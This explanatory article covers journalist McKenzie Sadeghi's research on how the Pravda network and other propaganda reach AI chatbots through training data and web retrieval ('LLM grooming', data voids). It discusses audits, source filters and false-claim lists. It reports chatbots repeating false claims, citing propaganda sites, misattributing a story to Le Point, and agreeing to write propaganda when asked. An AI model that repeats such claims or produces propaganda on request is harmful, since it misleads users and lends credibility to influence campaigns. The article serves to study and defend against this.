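# McKenzie Sadeghi on what AI companies should do about false news claims in chatbots

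## Who McKenzie Sadeghi is and how chatbots come to repeat false news

McKenzie Sadeghi is a journalist who studies how state propaganda reaches AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. She led the work on AI and foreign influence at NewsGuard, a US company founded in 2018 that employs journalists to rate the reliability of news sources and sells the ratings and related data. By June 2026 she had moved to Alethea, a New York company that sells software for spotting coordinated disinformation. In audits, an op-ed and interviews, she has argued that chatbots repeat false news claims because they draw on a web that propagandists flood with such claims. She also argues that AI companies need outside data on sources and false claims to keep their chatbots from repeating them.

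Sadeghi came to the subject through fact-checking. She has a journalism degree from Georgetown University and covered misinformation about the COVID-19 pandemic, elections and international conflicts at USA Today, according to her NewsGuard staff biography, *McKenzie Sadeghi*. She was NewsGuard's AI and foreign influence editor by July 2024, when Marco Werman interviewed her for The World's *Foreign actors stepping up propaganda ahead of US elections* (2024). She also became NewsGuard's director of intelligence products.

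The date of Sadeghi's move from NewsGuard to Alethea is uncertain by about seven months. Oppenheimer still quoted her as NewsGuard's editor in *Trusting chatbots for news?*, a Miami Herald column published after 30 September 2025. NewsGuard had put her biography into the past tense by 10 May 2026. On 17 June 2026 Alethea published her research summary, *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026), which lists Alethea as her employer. Her audits and op-ed all date from her time at NewsGuard, and the Alethea summary restates their findings.

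### How NewsGuard rates a source

Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, launched NewsGuard in March 2018. The company rates the sources behind 95% of online engagement with news in the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, France and Italy, according to NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026). A reliability rating is a score from 0 to 100. An analyst checks the site against nine criteria, and the site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives these weights:

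| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
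| Reveals who is in charge, including possible conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that failed only the first criterion would still score 78, which NewsGuard labels "generally credible". In practice, though, a site that fails one criterion tends to fail others. NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as one reason a site can fail the second, and a site that repeatedly leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected also fails the third. Failing all three lowers its score to 47.5. NewsGuard's *FAQ* says that it asks the publisher for comment before publishing a failing mark and that several senior editors review each write-up.

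Researchers outside NewsGuard have checked its scores. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* attributes the lower scores of small, highly partisan sites to their lack of editorial and transparency practices. It also cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which NewsGuard's ratings agreed with those of other raters.

The score applies to a whole site rather than to any one article, as Microsoft tells users on a support page, so it cannot settle whether a particular claim is true. NewsGuard keeps a separate catalogue of specific false claims in circulation, which supplied the test questions for Sadeghi's audits. The company's customers include AI companies, search engines, advertisers and defence analysts, according to NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability*.

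### How a chatbot answers a news question

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that engineers train to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Training stops at some date, so the model alone has no information about later events, such as last night's missile strike. To cover recent events, the chatbot uses retrieval, which means searching the web or a database and using the results to write its answer.

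Roughly, the software turns a user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, alongside the question. The model then writes an answer, often with links, using the passages and what it learned in training. A false claim can get in through the training text, through the search results or while the model is writing the answer.

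*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), offers evidence on how false news could reach chatbots through training data. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training sets, for pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the two billion or so items in each monthly release.

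A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter and deduplicate data before training. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checking how it continued. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It did not reproduce any text from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material, so the test could not determine whether models have absorbed Pravda's content.

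A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim that was not in its training data if a page making the claim ranks high enough in the results. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, shows that the ranking can depend on the search terms. The network's French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine". But when VIGINUM searched for the odd string "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023, the site appeared at the top of Google's results.

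The rare query is an example of a data void, a topic with little reliable information online, so unreliable pages dominate search results. In *AI and Data Voids*, an op-ed for the website Lawfare, Sadeghi (2025) takes the term from Microsoft researchers and illustrates it with a Danish pilot who never existed. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that an F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died there. Until then, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America. Nobody had had a reason to write a page saying that no such pilot existed. The Danish military denied the story to NewsGuard, but the chatbots of You.com and Meta repeated it as fact.

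False news can also enter at a third point, when the model writes its answer. A model can turn "Russian media reported" into a statement of fact, or treat a fake newspaper as a real one. Sadeghi gives the examples of the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", Russian propaganda fronts that chatbots treated as local papers. Later, during the 2026 US midterms, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

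The fix for a false claim depends on how it reached the chatbot. A company can block a bad domain during a web search, as DFRLab points out, but removing a claim from a trained model requires expensive retraining.

### The Pravda network

Sadeghi's main example is the Pravda network. In February 2024, VIGINUM described it as part of a system of 193 sites, which the agency named Portal Kombat. Of these, 147 were local news portals for Russian and Ukrainian readers, the oldest dating from 2013. Another 41, dating from 2022, were named after Ukrainian towns. The remaining five started in mid-2023, had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their web addresses, and were aimed at readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and English-speaking countries.

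The network then spread quickly. A year later, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the Washington research group American Sunlight Project, put it at 182 domains and subdomains, or 97 distinct sites. Some of the new sites covered African and Asian countries, and others covered NATO or individual leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. NewsGuard counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The totals differ partly because the groups include different sites. NewsGuard's 150 include about 40 Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine, which appear to be the 41 that VIGINUM put in a separate group.

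All three organisations agree that the sites publish no original articles. They copy from Russian news agencies, state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, and software translates the text. The translations can be crude. One article on the French site gave the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

The best-known number about the network, 3.6 million articles a year, is an estimate. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025, which averaged 213.4 articles. Multiplying by 97 gives about 20,700 for the whole network in that period (the report prints 20,273), and either figure comes to more than 3.6 million a year. The Serbian-language site alone supplied over half the articles in the sample, which also missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United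 States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The true output was therefore probably higher, though much of it is the same articles repeated in different languages.

The network has few readers. Its US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of its Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The five original sites had about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which VIGINUM did not consider a large audience either.

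The American Sunlight Project argued that the sites, which published millions of articles but had almost no readers, were intended for software to read. They had no search function and scrolled badly, and the first of them appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) for publishing large amounts of material so that AI models absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. It also suggested two other motives, which could operate at the same time. The sites may be meant to saturate the internet, and to make people see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim easier to believe.

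The argument from timing is weaker than it looks. VIGINUM found that the sites named after Ukrainian towns, which used the same template and automated copying, began in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The operators may have seen a new use for a system they already had. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives, but his remark does not tell us what the people who run Pravda intend.

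The meaning of LLM grooming has also changed. The American Sunlight Project was mainly worried about training data. Sadeghi's 2026 definition refers to what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which emphasizes search. This makes the claim easier to test, because a chatbot's links show some of what it retrieved.

In the same summary, Sadeghi writes that three independent investigations, by NewsGuard, the American Sunlight Project and VIGINUM, made "the finding" credible. The investigations corroborate one another on the network's existence and methods, but only NewsGuard's tested chatbots. The American Sunlight Project cited an earlier NewsGuard audit by Sadeghi as evidence that chatbots repeat Russian claims. NewsGuard, in turn, used the American Sunlight Project's figure of 3.6 million. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*,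 Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) gave it as the number of articles in 2024 and wrote that this mass of propaganda was now part of what Western AI systems put out, which a count of published articles cannot show.

### Sadeghi's diagnosis

Sadeghi's explanation starts with a change in how chatbots handle breaking news. They used to say they couldn't answer questions about it because their training ended on a certain date. She told Oppenheimer that in the year before their interview, almost all the leading chatbots had begun to search the web in real time, including social media, and so to draw on "a very polluted information ecosystem". By her account, a chatbot can get worse at news even as its underlying model improves, because the old refusals had kept out some of the bad material.

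In her account, chatbots are more likely to repeat false news when a story is obscure or the language has little fact-checking. Reporters had covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha heavily in many languages, and when NewsGuard asked about it, every chatbot except the Chinese company DeepSeek's correctly called it a Russian atrocity. In NewsGuard's January 2025 test across seven languages, chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

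Sadeghi thinks the problem extends beyond the Pravda sites. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing them but still repeated Russian claims and linked to other propaganda sites. "The problem isn't the source, it's the saturation of the narrative," she wrote. This view is slightly at odds with her employer's main product, which rates sources, and it is why she so strongly emphasizes data about individual claims.

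Her last point is that false claims are harder to see in a chatbot than on a social network. A false post leaves a public trail of shares and comments, and a fact-checker can flag it, but a chatbot answers in a private conversation that outsiders cannot inspect. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only about one in ten US adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Among those who got any news from chatbots, 24% said it was easy to tell what was true.

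Outsiders can't see those conversations, so they have to ask the chatbots their own questions and count the bad answers. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten chatbots repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in August 2026 using false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

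## What Sadeghi asks AI companies to do

Sadeghi made her proposals in her June 2025 Lawfare op-ed, the Pravda audit and interviews. She asked AI companies directly for some changes and implied others by describing what chatbots do wrong. NewsGuard, her employer at the time, sometimes asked for more than she did.

| Remedy | Sadeghi | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or exclude sources by reliability during retrieval | Asked for it | Sells the ratings |
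| Check questions and answers against a live list of false claims | Asked for it | Sells the list |
| Show users and researchers what the chatbot retrieved and how it used it | Did not ask for it, but criticised citations that mix good and bad sources | Sells a browser extension that scores cited sources |
| Decline or hedge when there are no reliable sources | Implied it, by criticising chatbots' reluctance to say "I don't know" | Counts non-responses as failures in its monthly audits |
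| Keep human analysts involved | Implied it, by contrasting human-led tests with ordinary AI safety testing | Sells testing and briefings by its analysts |

In her June 2026 summary for Alethea, by contrast, Sadeghi asks nothing of AI companies. She addresses organisations worried about false claims about themselves and offers them Alethea's detection software.

### Why blocking Pravda is not enough

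Sadeghi argues in Lawfare that trying to stop chatbots from using the Pravda sites would fail for two reasons. The network keeps adding domains, so a company that blocked every existing site could soon face new ones. The sites also only copy other people's material, so the same claims could still reach a chatbot from Russian state media or pro-Kremlin influencers.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), a December announcement, put the number of sites in the network above 200, up from about 150 in March.

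Her evidence for the second reason is NewsGuard's May 2025 audit. She doesn't say how many chatbots had dropped Pravda but still repeated Russian claims, or how often they did so, so it is hard to tell how much the blocking helped. The finding is also evidence against only the narrowest kind of filter. Sadeghi calls the replacement sites unreliable Russian propaganda sources, so a company that screened every source for reliability might have excluded them too.

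In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that it was "impossible" for AI companies to simply filter out Pravda. By June, Sadeghi's wording had softened to "difficult for AI companies on their own", in an op-ed that also recommended outside data.

### Filtering sources during retrieval

Sadeghi suggests that AI companies use FAILSafe, NewsGuard's data service on foreign influence campaigns, to identify the sites involved and remove them from the sources their chatbots consider when answering news questions.

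The strongest version of this would check every source, not only known offenders. The software would look up the reliability rating of each site in the search results, then remove or demote low-rated sites before the model read anything. It could treat new domains as unproven until someone had rated them, which would deal with much of the problem of new Pravda sites. NewsGuard took the idea furthest in 2026 with its own chatbot, which answers only from news sites the company considers reliable.

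Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, found that relying on the model to avoid bad sources did not work well. Jankowicz runs the American Sunlight Project, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of current AI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which could describe Pravda as unreliable. GPT-4o still cited Pravda in response to five of seven prompts, and o3, which OpenAI built to reason for longer before answering, did so for two of seven. When they asked GPT-4o about missile strikes on the Ukrainian city of Sumy in April 2025, it cited a Pravda article from October 2024 about different strikes.

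Seven prompts are too few to estimate a rate, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, but the test shows that a model can correctly describe a source in one answer and then rely on it in another. Freuden and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to get better at evaluating sources themselves, whereas Sadeghi wants companies to supply them with outside evaluations.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues ran a larger test in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). They took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 on each of five topics, and put each claim to four assistants in six wordings. Some wordings were phrased as if from a user who wanted to check the claim, and others as if from a user who believed it. The researchers then looked up ratings of the cited sites, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, and used a language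 model to judge whether the cited pages supported what the assistants wrote.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing disinformation | Statements with support in cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

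Non-credible sources were rare, but the two OpenAI models cited so many pages that about one conversation in seven included disinformation. Perplexity cited far fewer pages, and its answers were at least as well supported, so being more selective doesn't seem to have weakened them. On the war in Ukraine, the researchers found around 130 disinformation sources across the four assistants, about three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda. A single unreliable page can also affect much of an answer. In the Qwen answers that used an unreliable source, unreliable evidence supported about 60% of the statements.

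When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, its share of credible sources rose from 70% to 86%, and its share of non-credible ones fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. This somewhat supports Freuden and colleagues' view that better reasoning would help. However, GPT-5 itself determined when to switch, and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have differed from the rest.

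Even if AI companies filtered out every unreliable source, their systems would still make errors when writing answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026. They split the AI Overviews that appeared above the results into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7%.

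An unsupported claim may still be true, and Google told Huo that Overviews sometimes combine several pages and run extra searches in the background. More important for Sadeghi's proposal, a source's credibility had little to do with whether the Overview reported it accurately. If a company restricted its chatbot to excellent newspapers, the chatbot could still misreport them.

The case of Jepp Hansen, the invented Danish F-16 instructor, shows another limit of source filters. A filter would have removed the Russian state media reports of his death and the sites that copied them. But no reliable outlet had written about him, so the model would have had no relevant sources. If a user had asked how Hansen died, the model might have accepted the premise and made up an answer.

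### Checking answers against known false claims

Sadeghi's other direct request is that AI companies use live data on false claims as a guardrail, meaning a check that runs alongside the model. She recommends this because she sees the problem as "the saturation of the narrative", and the same false claim can move from one website to another.

Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, explained how this works at a webinar in December 2025. The software compares the user's question and the model's answer with a list of known false claims. If either matches an entry, the software gives the model that entry and its debunking to use in the response. NewsGuard combined the list with a source filter based on its ratings of 35,000 publishers.

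One advantage of a claim list is that it needs only one entry per false claim, however many articles repeat it. Sadeghi and Blachez counted only 207 false claims on the whole Pravda network. NewsGuard's Steven Brill told the webinar that Pravda had published about 18,000 articles on each false claim, but this looks like the estimated 3.6 million articles a year divided by 207, which would assume that every article on the network repeats one of those claims.

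NewsGuard tested the combined system with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. The ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, but NewsGuard's filtered model never did. The filtered model also declined to write a propaganda article for Pravda, though several of the chatbots had agreed to.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easy for the filtered model. Brill said the debunks were "the only data that our machine had", so the test shows that a model will use a correct answer when the software supplies one, but reveals little about claims that are not on the list. NewsGuard gave no score for the same model without the filters, or with only one of them, so it is unclear which filter produced the result. The sample was also small. A model that repeated false claims 5% of the time would still answer 30 prompts without a mistake about one time in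 five.

Public fact-checks already provide some of this information. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. A private list would therefore add the most for claims too new or obscure to have a published fact-check, but analysts have also had the least time to investigate those claims. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its June audit that false claims can affect chatbots' answers before accurate reporting is available.

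In Hansen's case, the list would have been no use until someone had checked the story. Once the Danish Defence Command had denied it to NewsGuard, chatbots could have used a single entry to answer almost any question about the dead instructor in the story. The software would have had to match more than the name, because the command's spokesperson told NewsGuard that several of its employees were called Jepp Hansen. Otherwise, it might have told users that a real person did not exist.

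### Showing what the chatbot retrieved

Sadeghi complains that the citations chatbots already show don't distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Sadeghi and Blachez describe a chatbot that correctly doubted a claim that Donald Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Alexandroupolis, Greece, but listed three Pravda articles making the claim among its sources. Labels on the sources would address this complaint without any further disclosure. In her op-ed, audits and quoted interviews, Sadeghi never explicitly asks AI companies to disclose what their chatbots retrieve.

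NewsGuard (2026) began selling such labels that May, when it expanded its browser extension to cover ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension puts a reliability rating beside each source the chatbot cites. A link to the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, appears with a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. Users pay $4.95 a month, and the AI companies don't have to change anything.

With full disclosure, a company would go further and show, for each answer, the search queries, the pages they returned, the pages the model read and the passage behind each statement. Researchers could then tell whether an error came from the search or from how the model wrote the answer.

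At the moment they have to work backwards from the citations, which are incomplete. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, identified 24,060 statements but could check only 12,175 against a cited source. Google gave no citation for the others, or the researchers could not open a page that might have supported the statement.

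Disclosure helps only people who look at it, and many won't. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks from search results to websites by 38%. Detailed records could also help propagandists learn which pages chatbots use. Vykopal and colleagues considered a similar risk before publishing their evaluation method and decided that the benefits of openness outweighed it.

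A user who asked about Hansen could have seen that every source for the story was a Russian outlet or one of its imitators. Labels on the Pravda links would have shown NewsGuard's score of 7.5 out of 100. Researchers with access to the full search results could have spotted the data void, because no page from before the strike mentioned such a pilot.

### Saying that reliable evidence is missing

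Sadeghi told Oppenheimer that chatbots have become less reliable on recent news partly because they now avoid saying "I don't know". beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that non-responses in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, which fits her account. Her criticism implies that chatbots should admit when they lack good evidence, though she did not ask companies to bring the non-responses back.

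Sadeghi does not think general disclaimers are enough. AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong or out of date, but she argues that people accept the answers anyway because they sound polished and confident. She adds that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots to make unsubstantiated stories look credible. An outlet quoting a chatbot can easily leave out the warning at the bottom of the chat window. The warning is also the same for every answer, so it gives users no reason to trust a well-documented account of the Bucha massacre more than a story about Jepp Hansen.

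More specific caveats can also fail if they come too late. Huo reports that in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, NewsGuard asked Meta AI about a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told Huo that such caveats are better than nothing but do not excuse repeating disinformation first.

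A useful hedge would therefore come at the start and refer to the claim itself. The software could check whether any reliable source supported the claim and, if none did, include that fact in the answer. Some companies already do something similar. ISD, a London think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that Google's Gemini often displayed safety warnings on prompts for which other chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources. Google also says it holds back AI Overviews on sensitive or rapidly changing topics. Microsoft's Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared with the company.

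NewsGuard's scoring gives companies little reason to do this, because its fail rate includes non-responses such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". Yet in its December 2025 test, NewsGuard gave its own model credit for pointing out that no reliable source supported a claim. Only the second answer gives the user information about the claim, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Outright refusals also have a drawback, because they may send users to ordinary search results, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

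The day after the strike, the best available answer about Hansen would have been that Russian media had reported his death and no reliable source had confirmed that he existed. A chatbot could have given that answer before anyone had debunked the story, and it would have been accurate even if the story had later proved true.

### Keeping human analysts involved

Sadeghi contrasts NewsGuard's tests with ordinary AI safety testing because people lead NewsGuard's tests, using journalists' methods such as verifying sources and tracing where claims came from. She is praising her own team's approach, but this implies that AI companies should use it too. The show notes for her SecureTalk podcast interview, *How Russian Disinformation Networks Are Poisoning AI Chatbots* (2025), include the more explicit line "Human oversight remains essential", but do not quote her as saying it.

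NewsGuard offers AI companies periodic tests by its analysts and briefings on new false claims. The companies could also employ their own analysts. A former senior policy official at Twitter and Twitch argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Companies Have a News Problem* that AI companies should hire more people with journalism training and give them real authority.

The Hansen case is a good argument for human analysts. The answer was not on the web, so better search could not have found it. Someone had to ask the Danish military. People can also catch mistakes in automated checks. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared its software's verdicts with those of human coders, who disagreed with the software 19 times. In 16 of those cases, the coders thought the source supported the statement and the software had missed it.

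But analysts can check only a tiny fraction of what chatbots write. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit covered 330 responses, 30 from each of 11 chatbots. Checkers are also scarce in some of the languages where they are most needed. Sadeghi points to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. Human analysts are therefore best placed to investigate new claims and test the automated systems, which have to check the answers.

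### What the companies say they already do

AI companies were slow to respond publicly to Sadeghi's findings. Sadeghi (2024) published an audit that June on fake local news sites, and NewsGuard sent a version naming the companies to the US AI Safety Institute and the European Commission. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, the centre invited all ten companies to comment and none did.

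Several companies did comment on NPR's test in 2026. OpenAI pointed Huo to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including that they should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said it designs Claude to provide accurate and balanced information and to note when claims are disputed or a source has a particular viewpoint. Meta said it filters its models' training data and gives the models safety-focused training.

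OpenAI's policy resembles source filtering, except that it relies on the model to judge which sources are reliable. Some evidence suggests that models now do this better than the ones Freuden and colleagues tested. When NewsGuard asked about a petition against Taiwan's president in the same test, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Anthropic's statement describes something closer to hedging, and Meta's is about training, which Sadeghi's proposals mostly leave aside. None of the three told NPR that it used outside reliability ratings or a list of false claims, and none offered to disclose what its chatbot retrieves.

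Bertuzzi (2026), in *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*, reports that Chiara Zannini, an EU official, urged AI developers in April 2026 to work together to identify grooming. This could help with the problem of new domains that Sadeghi describes, since a company that spotted one could warn the others. The call coincided with a report that Russia and China were increasingly using AI for information manipulation, including by polluting training data. A source filter can't stop claims that a model learned in training, but a false-claim list could catch them, because the software checks the model's answer wherever a claim came from.

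## Whether flooding is the cause and how often chatbots fail

Sadeghi recommends that AI companies filter out propagandists' sites and claims. This makes sense if, as she argues, chatbots repeat false news because propagandists have flooded the web with it. But if the main cause is that no reliable source has covered a topic, publishing reliable reporting and warning users where there is little of it would help more.

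How often chatbots fail matters too, because a rare fault might not justify an expensive remedy. Most of the figures come from NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in them.

### NewsGuard's audits in 2024 and 2025

NewsGuard's analysts take false claims from the company's catalogue and test every chatbot on each claim with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt is an open question about the claim, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and a malign prompt requests content that spreads it.

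Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*, tested ten chatbots on 19 claims from John Mark Dougan's network of fake local news sites. Each chatbot received three prompts per claim, for a total of 570 answers. Of these, 152 repeated the claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Her headline rate of 31.75% includes both groups. The rate for outright repetition alone is 26.7%.

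One malign prompt asked the chatbots to write a headline and summary about "Olesya Movchan", an invented whistleblower who had supposedly exposed a Ukrainian troll factory. Eight of the ten complied. Because the prompt contained the claim, a chatbot could comply without having come across the propaganda. But some answers included details from the original fake story that were not in the prompt, so those chatbots had probably found or learned the story elsewhere.

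The March 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 claims that the Pravda network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 18.22% gave no answer and 48.22% debunked it. Seven of the eight chatbots that showed sources cited Pravda at least once.

The audit does not show that Pravda caused most of the false answers. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article making such a claim, and some of those 56 debunked it. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link. Some may have come from the two chatbots that never showed sources, and others may have drawn on the outlets that Pravda copies.

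| NewsGuard audit | Repeated a false claim | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, fake local news sites | 31.75% | 25% | 43% |
| August 2024, monthly audit | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| March 2025, Pravda network | 33.55% | 18.22% | 48.22% |
| July 2025, monthly audit | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025, monthly audit | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the false information rate rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. But the fail rate, which also counts non-responses, fell from 49% to 35% because non-responses had disappeared, and debunks rose from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged the fall in its press release, but wrote in the subheading above it that the average fail rate had doubled.

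The chatbots no longer refused questions, and they gave both more false answers and more correct ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a real increase but far from a doubling.

Even that increase may depend partly on the month chosen. The false-claim rate in July 2025 was 20%, only two points higher than in August 2024. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had less fast-moving news and fewer "information voids" than June, when the fail rate was 40%. Each audit uses new claims, so a higher rate can result from harder questions as well as worse chatbots.

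The scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. beSpacific lists the August 2025 rates of false answers, which run from 10% for Anthropic's Claude and 16.67% for Google's Gemini to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers, Gemini five and Pi 17. Chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, though not the much larger gap between Claude and Pi. Claude's true rate on such questions could plausibly have been from about 4% to 26%.

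### The case for data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested Sadeghi's diagnosis directly in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They adapted five prompts from the Pravda audit and wrote three about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked. The other five concerned obscure details that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered. The researchers ran every prompt four times on each chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers.

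Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda. Fourteen of the links came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the obscure ones, and none from the three broad claims. The researchers argued that if Pravda had groomed the models, links to it would have appeared across all kinds of questions. They concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find little else.

This is good evidence that Pravda had not distorted these chatbots' answers about the war in general, but it does less to explain why chatbots repeat false claims. Only four of the answers that linked to Pravda used it to support a claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had another basis. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The researchers thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made things up, since several gave the same false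 answers and none invented web addresses, but they did not test this.

The sample is also smaller than the number of answers suggests. Each chatbot answered the same 13 prompts eight times, and three of the four rarely changed their answers, so the repetition adds little information about how the chatbots would handle other claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

### The dispute over NewsGuard's methods

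The same researchers had already criticised the 33% figure in a July 2025 Al Jazeera op-ed, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. They wrote that NewsGuard had not published its prompts and had refused to share them with journalists, so nobody could replicate the audit. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has given researchers "fresher" claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to run a new test, but they still can't check the original audit.

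NewsGuard adds that later tests will give different results because companies update their chatbots, fact-checks appear, and its audits test claims in the month they are spreading. This is a reasonable defence of the monthly audits, but a weaker one of the Pravda audit, which used claims the network had spread at various times between April 2022 and February 2025.

The critics' second objection was that two thirds of the prompts either presented a falsehood as fact or were meant to provoke one. NewsGuard calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some users arrive with false assumptions and propagandists do use chatbots to write propaganda. Both uses are worth testing. But NewsGuard gives each type of prompt equal weight, and propagandists are surely not a third of the people who ask chatbots about the news. The combined rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will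 get a false answer. Separate rates for each type of prompt would help.

The op-ed also objected that NewsGuard counted answers urging caution as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's scoring rules, an answer does count as misinformation if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". NewsGuard does not respond to this objection in its FAQ. Its closest response elsewhere is its defence of counting non-responses as failures, in which it argues that AI developers increasingly want to answer news questions accurately rather than avoid them.

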